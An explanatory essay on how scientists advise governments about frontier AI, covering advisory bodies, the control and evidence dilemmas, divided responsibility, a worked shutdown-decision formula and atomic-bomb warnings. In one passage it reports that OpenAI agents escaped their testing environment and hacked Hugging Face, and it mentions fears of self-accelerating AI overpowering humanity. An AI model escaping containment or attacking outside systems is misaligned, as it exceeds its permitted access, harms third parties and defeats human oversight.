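# Scientists as advisers to governments on AI: how politicians, scientists and citizens share responsibility for preparing

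## What science advice is and why advanced AI makes it hard

Science advice is scientific knowledge supplied to people who make public decisions, such as ministers, legislators, mayors and their officials. A health minister who asks whether a vaccine protects people over 70 wants science advice. A minister who asks how much to spend on vaccine research is dealing with policy for science, the rules and budgets by which governments fund and organise research. People confuse the two because the same bodies often handle both, and most high-level science councils work mainly on the research system. A government can therefore have an eminent science council but nobody assigned to explain how a new technology will affect its schools or hospitals.

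Advisers also leave the decisions to politicians. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser to the UK government, explained this in a talk described in Rice University's *Why governments need science advice*. Her job is to make sure that the government has excellent advice when it decides, but "I cannot make them use that advice". Ministers have to weigh the science against cost, public opinion and their other priorities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists learned to describe this division of roles carefully. McLean preferred to speak of ministers "taking account of" scientific advice, because "following" it suggests that the scientists made the decision.

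Governments get science advice in six main forms:

- A chief scientist is one person who answers a government's questions and brings in other experts. The United States appointed the first in 1957, the United Kingdom followed in 1964, and Quebec has had one since 2011.
- A standing council is a permanent group of senior scientists, usually with some members from industry and civil society.
- A temporary panel works on one question, delivers its report and dissolves.
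- An academy report comes from a national academy, a society of distinguished researchers who elect their own members, often at a government's request.
- An embedded adviser is a scientist who works inside a ministry or a legislator's office.
- An international assessment is a review of the research that experts from many countries write for all their governments. AI has the International AI Safety Report and a newer United Nations scientific panel.

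Governments also run specialist committees on subjects such as food safety and the environment. The United Kingdom has more than seventy, and the United States and Japan have hundreds each. Much of their work is routine because what they review, such as a food additive, does not change during the review.

### Regional governments and their powers over AI

A regional government is a public authority below the national level with its own powers. Examples include US states, Canadian provinces, German Länder, Spain's autonomous communities and English city regions with elected mayors. Their powers depend on the national constitution or the statute that created them, so an English city region may lack powers that a US state has.

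Few of these authorities have any say over computer chips, export controls or military AI, but they run many of the services in which residents encounter AI. Nearly all of them buy software, and they can use the contract to set which test results the supplier must show, who may see the data and how the authority can leave. Many run or supervise schools and so decide whether pupils use AI tutors. Some run hospitals or license doctors, and some direct police forces that may want face recognition. They are often also responsible for consumer protection, which covers chatbots that mislead customers, and for emergency response. If criminals use AI to attack a water supplier, local emergency services have to deal with the water shortage, wherever the model was trained.

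A few regional governments also regulate the companies that build the models. In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for the staff of AI laboratories. It covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, as well as the European Union's Code of Practice. Most regions have no leading developer based there, so their practical concern is how their own services and residents use AI.

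### What frontier AI can do in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One such model can write prose, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. The newsletter writer thezvi recounts in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, the model of the San Francisco company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Models also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, raised their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such capabilities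 are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do best where a computer can check the answer and worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

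A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If a panel takes a year to report, the models it describes will have an eighth of the time horizon of those on sale when the report comes out, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The International AI Safety Report ran into this problem almost at once. In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) announced an interim update. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence from before December 2025. It reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. The two measures are not comparable, since "reliably" means a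 much higher success rate than 35%, but a minister who read the February report that autumn would have had an outdated picture of what agents could do.

### The control dilemma

Slow advice matters more because governments often cannot step in later, as David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) explains that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that it does or will do harm and being able to change it to avoid that harm. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the control dilemma. Early on, a government could change almost anything but does not know what to change. By the time it knows, change has become slow and expensive. In a shorter version, Collingridge wrote, "When change is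 easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018).

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the way cars would change social life. British politicians were trying to control cars that summer. Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the UK Parliament, shows that on 20 July one member of the House of Commons proposed that the government refuse to register any car capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, wanted to keep any car that could exceed fifteen on the level off the public highway. He complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the surface of the roads. Parliament could easily have passed such a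 rule in 1908, but it would have been aimed at dust and road damage, not the harms that emerged later. Today those harms are easy to list, but a government that wants to reduce them also has to deal with fuel supply, suburbs and millions of jobs.

That rigidity is partly technical, because other technologies come to depend on the first one. It is also partly political, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. With AI, dependence can develop within months. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These researchers work at a company that makes such agents, so their answers are a poor guide to how much a school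 or hospital would give up, but few of them would have had a comparable tool a few years earlier.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and is easy to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list his other remedies, including keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. They also complain that many scholars cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument.

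Croy makes the sharper objection that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that a government as ignorant of the future as Collingridge supposed cannot tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Croy thinks ignorance comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of the electric car than forecasters in 1908 could about the car. Croy concludes that a society should make sure some of the options it develops are easy to correct, and rely more on prediction as its predictions improve.

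This is a good argument against making correctability the rule for a whole technology, but it is weaker for the decisions regional governments usually face. A province that wants an AI tutor for its schools can ask the supplier for quotes on a one-year and a ten-year contract. The difference is roughly what it would pay for the freedom to change its mind.

### The evidence dilemma

The second difficulty is how much proof a government should ask for before it acts. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act too early may "entrench" measures that do not work, or even do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A bad rule, like a bad technology, can become hard to change once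 officials and firms have organised their work around it.

Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a model's effects on jobs or on children's learning take years to show. Tests before release cannot replace this evidence, since performance in them does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Companies already hold some evidence but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they have reasons not to share it.

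METR ran into that last obstacle in the autumn of 2026. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed much of the gain came from AI itself. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

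Readers then had to argue over the parts that were published. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of runaway AI progress objects that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, fears that AI that speeds up its own development could lead to systems able to overpower humanity, but she also wants far more concrete evidence. A minister cannot settle that disagreement from the published pages, and must either act now, trusting METR's judgment of data the minister has never seen, or wait for Anthropic's permission to see it.

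### Power to steer and proof

The two dilemmas overlap, since both begin with a government that knows too little. They can come apart, though, and the remedies differ.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Even if a government later obtained perfect proof that the model helps criminals, it would lack the power to steer, because the criminals would still have their copies. At Anthropic in 2026, at least the company had that power, since it could have slowed its own work whenever it chose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But outsiders had no proof of how fast the company's work was going.

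More research or better access for outside evaluators would help supply the missing proof, but a published model still couldn't be recalled. A government therefore needs a rule or contract term already in force on the day of release, and it has to adopt one while the evidence is still thin. An adviser who says only that "more evidence is needed" may be right about the science and still let the government miss the last point at which acting is easy.

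An advisory process on AI has seven tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Politicians, scientists and citizens settle who is responsible for what, so that no one can later pass off a political choice as a scientific finding.
2. Somebody raises the alarm, often before any government has asked.
3. The government sets up an advisory body, chooses its members and gives it a mandate, meaning its written question, powers and deadline.
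4. The advisers judge evidence that is incomplete and that ages while they read it.
5. Citizens take part, because expertise alone cannot settle how much risk a society should accept.
6. The advice reaches the regional government that has to act on it, which may have no science office to receive it.
7. The advisers press for the advice to be used, and somebody checks its uptake, the extent to which the decision follows the advice. McLean puts writing the report at about 10% of the work, and calls taking it to the people who should use it "the real work".

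## Dividing responsibility between politicians, scientists and citizens

Responsibility has two senses, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. Backward-looking responsibility is blame after a harm, when people work out who caused it and who should pay or resign. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prepare for a harm that has not happened yet. Both came up in Britain in late November 2026, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced the government to take some services offline. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and asked the country's most senior civil servant to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The investigation may lead to blame, while the review is a step in preparing for future attacks and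 includes departments that had no part in this one.

To blame an official fairly, an inquiry has to show that the official contributed to the harm, could have known about it and could have acted differently, but being able to reduce a danger is enough to give someone a duty to prepare for it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that when a harm has many causes, public debate should concentrate on forward-looking duties, because people who fear blame put their effort into defending themselves. Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that a duty has little force if those who ignore it never become guilty of anything. For AI, Nussbaum's position seems stronger. A government that gives someone the job of preparing should also set a date for checking the work, after which a failure counts against that person.

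### The problem of many hands

A second difficulty is that when many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to find anyone who answers for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this problem its name in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980). Thompson had public officials in mind, but frontier AI also involves company staff. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In a case like that, engineers build the testing environment, managers approve the test, the victim looks after its own defences and legislators decide how much containment the law requires. Each can truthfully say that their part alone did not cause the break-in.

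Thompson wanted each official to answer for their own contribution, however many others contributed, provided they acted knowingly and without compulsion. Thompson rejected both letting the person at the top take all the blame and blaming the organisation as a whole. The first soon becomes a ritual in which a leader accepts "full responsibility" and nothing follows, and the second gives no individual a reason to behave differently next time.

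This test can fail to identify anyone responsible, because a large system can cause harm even when everyone in it has acted reasonably. Thompson later suggested making named people responsible for the design of the organisation itself. They would have a forward-looking duty to check, before an accident, whether all the reasonable parts add up to a safe whole.

A similar problem arises when scientists advise governments. The adviser only advised, the minister relied on the experts, the official who wrote the mandate left out the question that mattered, and nobody asked the voters. McLean is right that she cannot make ministers use her advice, but each of these people can say something similar. The division of labour must therefore make someone responsible for each part of the decision.

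### What scientists answer for

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, tried to define where the scientist's role ends. In "Science and Trans-Science" (1972) he used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation causes mutations. In principle an experiment could settle it, but any effect would be so small that researchers would need billions of mice to detect it. Another was the chance of a very rare reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by building a great many reactors and running them for thousands of years. Weinberg also included questions of value, such as which fields of research most deserve public money. He thought scientists had a duty to say where the science stops. Beyond that point,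 in his view, they had no special claim to decide, and the public had a right to take part.

Some questions about AI fit this description well. On 29 November 2026 the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sent a warning to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgment that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Testing this directly would require building one of those systems, which would already create the danger.

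Other open questions about AI are scientific ones that researchers have not finished answering, or that outsiders cannot answer because a company holds the data. More money or access can settle these questions but not trans-scientific ones, so advisers should say which kind they are dealing with. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, noticed in the 1980s that agencies, companies and campaigners argue over this boundary and tend to draw it where it suits them. A developer that dislikes a finding can say the matter is beyond science, and a regulator that wants to avoid public argument can say that science can settle it.

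Weinberg largely assumed that values stay out of scientists' work as long as they keep to questions they can answer. The philosopher Heather Douglas denies this in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). A scientist who judges uncertain evidence can mistakenly call a harmless thing dangerous or a dangerous thing harmless. Requiring stronger evidence of danger makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The data cannot show how strong the evidence should be, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

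Douglas's best-known case concerns rats that had received dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and leads to tighter rules, which protect health and cost industry money. Counting them as healthy does the reverse. Pathologists make this choice when they examine the slides, long before anyone writes a report for a minister.

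Everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent about the foreseeable results of their mistakes, and Douglas sees no reason to excuse scientists. She says they can use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but never as evidence. For example, disliking AI companies doesn't justify an evaluator in calling a model dangerous, but the evaluator may say that 90% confidence is too little to call it safe, given what would happen if that judgment were wrong.

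The AI Security Institute's directors made a choice of this sort in their letter when they asked for reliable evidence that safety techniques will work. Writers more afraid of needless restrictions would have asked for evidence that the techniques will fail. The directors' choice is easy to defend for a technology that could do irreversible harm, but the defence depends on a view about whether it is worse to trust techniques that fail or to impose restrictions that aren't needed.

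Critics answer that this takes a decision away from voters, who never chose the pathologists or the institute's directors to decide how cautious their country should be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already suggested a way to avoid this in 1956. Scientists can report how probable a claim is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave politicians to decide whether that is probable enough. The institute did something like this when it wrote "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", in a passage Burnham read to MPs.

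Douglas replies that a probability also depends on earlier choices, such as how to classify the slides or which tests to run. She is right, but Jeffrey's advice still reduces how many decisions scientists make for other people. An adviser can ask the government beforehand which mistake it considers worse, then give the probability and name the choices that affect it most. The remaining choices are too small and too frequent for a minister to supervise, so scientists have to answer for their own judgment in making them.

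### Four roles for an adviser

How far an adviser should go beyond the evidence depends on the decision, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Pielke describes four roles:

- A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in what anyone does with them.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask, and keeps to those.
- An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for a particular policy.
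- An honest broker sets out the range of options, so that others can choose according to their own values.

Pielke uses two examples to show when each role fits. In the first, people in a building hear that a tornado may be coming. They all want to live, so once someone has checked the forecast, they know whether to go to the basement. In the second, the same people argue about abortion, and biology cannot bring them to agree. The pure scientist and the science arbiter are enough when people share a goal and the uncertainty is low. When values conflict or the uncertainty is high, an adviser who joins in becomes either an issue advocate, who narrows the options, or an honest broker, who expands or clarifies them.

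Pielke accepts advocacy as a normal part of democracy. The Franck Report of 1945, in which physicists urged the US government not to drop an atomic bomb on Japan without warning, was open advocacy. He objects to hidden advocacy, in which a scientist presents a political preference as though it followed from the data.

Most large decisions about AI resemble the abortion argument more than the tornado. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely it is and what they would give up to avoid it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, 2026). An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's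 *Iron Makes Iron*, agrees that humans must keep practical control of AI companies. But the employee warns that fear of self-improvement may lead to policies that ignore the harm they could do to economic growth, biomedicine and national security. Both writers make their position clear, so a minister can use their arguments and allow for their points of view. That would be harder if an official panel argued for a policy and presented its argument as science.

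Some scholars object that neutral advice is impossible, because somebody always picks the questions and every list of options leaves some out. The AI Security Institute's history supports this objection. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for it, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said of its staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be." He added that they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Even if the scientists were as impartial as he said, a politician had announced which risks they would study.

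This objection refutes the claim that an adviser can have no values, but an honest broker does not need to make that claim. Pielke expects honest brokers to be mainly committees whose members disagree. Readers can test a committee's report by checking whether each serious position in the debate appears in a form its supporters would accept. Some reports will do much better than others on this test, even if none is perfectly neutral. The politician is responsible for the questions left out of the committee's mandate.

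At the United Nations in September 2026, Burnham offered the UK as an "honest broker" between countries, as LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. This is Pielke's phrase, but Burnham used it in its older diplomatic sense. He wanted the countries to agree on a single set of principles, which makes the UK an issue advocate in Pielke's terms.

### What citizens can judge

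Jasanoff's "Technologies of Humility" (2003) gives a reason for involving citizens that would hold even if every adviser were impartial. Governments handle new technology with predictive methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and computer models. These methods work best on dangers somebody has already thought of, so they tend to neglect what nobody knows. Their technical form also discourages outsiders from challenging the assumptions behind them. Jasanoff wants governments to keep predicting but also to consider four subjects that these methods handle badly: how people frame the problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how society learns from what happens.

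For example, a regional police force might want face recognition software. The supplier can report how often the software matches the wrong person, but residents can help with four questions that this error rate doesn't answer. Framing means asking whether the region has a problem that better matching would solve, or too few detectives to follow up the matches. Vulnerability concerns which residents a wrong match would harm most, perhaps because they have an insecure immigration status or have had trouble with the police before. Distribution is about which neighbourhoods get the cameras and which get the benefit. Learning requires a way for the force to find out about its mistakes, including those the victims never report.

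Citizens do not need to understand how a model works to say how much risk they would accept for a faster diagnosis. They also know things that experts have missed. A ward nurse, for example, can describe what happens on a night shift when the software fails. Excluding citizens because they cannot judge technical matters would also mean excluding ministers, since most politicians cannot judge them either. Weinberg, who had every reason to defend experts, thought that an inquisitive public had made American reactors safer than Soviet ones.

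The objection does hold for disputed facts. If evaluators disagree about whether a model can design a pathogen, a majority vote will not show which side is right. People's quick opinions may also depend on the last story they read, so some governments use citizens' assemblies, where residents chosen by lot have time to question witnesses.

Citizens' responsibility is harder to define. They can inform themselves, report harms and vote, but nobody can dismiss them if they don't. In practice the duty passes to those who can be dismissed, and a politician who never asked residents about a risk cannot later claim that the residents accepted it. Scientists also have a duty to earn citizens' trust. McLean said at Rice University that "we have no right to expect people to believe what we say", and she recommends working with people a community already trusts, such as pastors.

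### What politicians owe

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral reason for leaders to prepare. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that traditional ethics dealt with neighbours and near consequences because human action did not reach much further. Modern technology can affect the whole planet and people not yet born, so duties have to grow with the power. Jonas took as his models the parent and the statesman, who owe care to people who depend on them and cannot expect the same in return. Future generations have no vote and cannot complain. He concluded that those with power have a duty to find out what it may do and, when the survival of humanity is at stake, to give a bad forecast more weight than a good one.

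The argument has reached party politics. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation and those to come* (2025) warns that developers do not know how to control an AI smarter than themselves.

One could object to Jonas's rule for forecasts that people can imagine a disaster arising from any technology, and that delay also has victims, such as patients who die waiting for a drug. He can answer that he meant the rule only for stakes as large as human survival, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that handles parking fines. More worryingly, Jonas wondered in the book whether an autocracy might serve the future better than a democracy, whose voters want benefits now. His account of the duty does not depend on this, and a democracy at least lets voters remove a leader who neglects the future, which an autocracy does not.

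If duties follow power, AI companies have some of the heaviest duties. OpenAI accepted part of this responsibility in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*, the company wrote that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". That gives elected leaders the choice, and many of them said that autumn that they wanted to make it.

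The widest statement came on 21 September in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Alexander Stubb launched it with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It had 22 signatories, among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and made three demands:

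- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations, meaning bodies such as the European Union, should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all parts of the world have scientific expertise.
- United Nations members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models pass certain levels of capability.

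The call names who should do what, which helps with the problem of many hands, but it does less to hold anyone accountable. The signatories set no deadline, and none promised a specific action by their own government. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding and does not specify the levels of capability, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The statement presents scientists as evaluators and mentions citizens only in the remark that "society must act now", without explaining how.

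Brakel welcomed the call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage the risks alone, but he wanted binding oversight. He also insisted that governments must not give the companies a liability shield, a law that protects them from being sued. Such a shield would remove companies' responsibility for harm they had already caused just as governments were asking them to take more responsibility for preventing future harm.

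Burnham did not sign, and a former Cabinet minister, Darren Jones, criticised him for it. But he told the United Nations that fundamental decisions about AI "must be taken by elected governments who serve working people". On 30 November he went further, telling a committee of MPs that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must be used for good ends such as medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

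Two of his other decisions that day are more relevant to responsibility. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, so one named person will answer for the government's preparations. He also had the institute's letter published, so anyone can now compare what he does with what his advisers told him.

The weak point in Burnham's plan is its timing. He wants the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit of large economies in November 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that, on the day he spoke to the MPs, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A company was still making the decision to slow a frontier model while the prime minister was asking for elected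 governments to shape AI's future.

President Donald Trump takes a different view, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The one merit of this arrangement is that everyone would know whom to blame, but blame comes after the harm and does little good if the harm is irreversible.

US state leaders have meanwhile claimed the duty for themselves. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, quotes a report in which California's expert advisers write of states' "fundamental obligation to their citizens to keep them safe". In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports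 the position of Governor Gavin Newsom's administration that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards.

Sceptics suspect that leaders who surround themselves with experts are looking for someone to blame. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, documented how politicians hand awkward decisions to other bodies partly to shift the blame. A leader can also delay a decision by waiting for another report, or present a political choice as something the science required.

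Without advisers, a minister could avoid responsibility just as easily and would be less well informed. A better approach is to publish the advice no later than the decision and have the minister explain any departure from it in writing. Even when following the advice, the minister should state the value judgment behind the decision, because making that judgment is not the advisers' job. The published advice can then be used to hold the minister to account. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the writer Tom Ough complains that it took a cyberattack and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham cannot now claim that he wasn't warned if he does too little.

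### One decision worked through

How dangerous an AI system must be before a state can order a company to shut it down is only partly a technical question. California has no such power yet, but in November 2026 its administration proposed one for imminent catastrophic threats, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Lawmakers first have to say what counts as a catastrophe. California's existing law, SB 53, covers incidents with 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that set the threshold for casualties at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*.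 These figures are judgments about what a society will put up with, and legislators have to defend them as such, because no experiment could show that one of them is correct.

Next comes the strength of the evidence. Suppose scientists put the chance that a system will cause a catastrophe at *p*. Call the harm of the catastrophe *L* and the harm of the shutdown *C*, which includes every hospital and business that loses a tool it relies on. Let *q* be the chance that the order works. A shutdown then prevents an expected harm of *p* × *q* × *L* at a cost of *C*, and it is worth ordering when

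*p* > *C* / (*q* × *L*).

Suppose two governors both accept their scientists' estimate that *p* is 1% and expect the order to work. One thinks the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the shutdown, so her threshold is 0.1% and she gives the order. The other agrees with her on all the science but thinks the catastrophe would be 20 times as bad, so his threshold is 5% and he leaves the system running. If copies of the model are running elsewhere and the order has only an even chance of working, both thresholds double, to 0.2% and 10%, and neither governor changes their decision.

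Weinberg would have pointed out that *p* may be trans-scientific for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and two careful teams could put it at 0.01% and 5%. Jonas would have refused to measure human extinction and lost business on the same scale. But the formula still helps divide responsibility. Scientists estimate *p*, the developer and its evaluators provide most of the available information about *q*, and people whom voters can remove from office should compare *L* with *C*.

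| Question | Kind | Who settles it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this system to cause a catastrophe soon? | Fact | Independent evaluators and government scientists | An honest estimate, its uncertainty and the choices of method behind it |
| Would an order stop every running copy? | Fact | The developer, with evaluators checking | Full disclosure and a shutdown procedure that the company has rehearsed |
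| Which services would fail without the system? | Fact | Public agencies and the staff who run the services | A current list of what depends on the system, and a fallback |
| How much death or damage counts as a catastrophe? | Value | The legislature, after hearing citizens | A threshold in law, with public reasons |
| How much worse is a missed catastrophe than a needless shutdown? | Value | The legislature, after hearing citizens | The standard of evidence that the law sets |
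| Should the state have this power? | Final choice | The legislature and the governor | The law, or the lack of one, at the next election |
| Should the state shut down this system today? | Final choice | One official whom the law names, subject to review by a court | The order, or the decision not to give it |

Deciding in advance who is responsible for what also makes blame fairer afterwards. Suppose scientists estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe, the official leaves the system running because that is below the 5% standard set by legislators, and the catastrophe happens. The estimate may still have been sound, since events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. The evaluators are responsible if they left out a test result, and the company is responsible if it overstated its ability to stop the model. If everyone else did their part, the legislators are responsible and should have to explain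 why they chose 5%.

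## Warning a government that has not asked

A legislature can set a standard for shutting down AI systems only after somebody has convinced it that a system might need to be shut down. Governments write mandates about dangers they already know of, so when scientists see a danger that no minister has heard of, they have to raise it themselves and decide how.

Scientists who send a private memorandum can include secrets and let a minister act without embarrassment, but the minister can also ignore it. A public letter is harder to ignore, though rivals and criminals can read it too. A single author can write quickly and precisely, while a thousand signatures show that the worry is widespread but limit the text to what all the signers will accept. If scientists report only a finding, they leave the politics to politicians, who may not know how to respond. Adding a demand makes clear what the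 scientists want done, but opponents of the demand may then reject the finding as well. Scientists also have to decide whether to publish the dangerous result itself.

### Three warnings about the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and settled in New York. Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms, he asked colleagues not to publish experiments that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, so Szilard turned to the US government. He and two other Hungarian physicists drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it.

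The Einstein–Szilard letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked for a secure supply of ore, help in finding money for experiments and an official to keep in touch with the physicists. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on 11 October and explained it to him in person. A government committee on uranium met ten days later. It approved $6,000 for materials and then made slow progress for more than a year.

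Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, had no clearance for their colleagues' radar work, so they worked on uranium. In March 1940 they calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb if someone could separate it out. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium. Their memorandum had a technical part and a plain-language part for officials. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, that Britain might not want to use a weapon that would kill so many civilians, and that the only effective reply to a German bomb was to threaten Germany with another. Mark Oliphant, their professor, passed it to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. A new committee, code-named MAUD, met in April and concluded in July 1941 that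 a bomb was feasible. Its report did more than Einstein's letter to launch the full American project.

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. The Nobel laureate James Franck chaired the group, which finished the report on 11 June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, attached a note pointing out that the scientists had not considered the lives a quick end to the war might save. Stimson's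 advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Its four scientific advisers, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Timing explains part of the difference. In 1939 and 1940 neither government had a policy on atomic bombs for the scientists to contradict, and the first step was cheap. By June 1945 the United States had spent nearly $2 billion, and Stimson's committee had made its recommendation. The messengers also differed. Sachs and Oliphant supported the warnings they delivered, while Compton weakened the one he forwarded.

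But the Franck Report would probably have failed even with a better messenger. In March 1945 Szilard had gone back to Einstein for another letter to Roosevelt, who died before acting on it. In May Szilard made his case in person to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but did not persuade him. The biggest change since 1939 was that Szilard, who had then told the government how it might get a weapon before its enemy, was now asking it to hold back.

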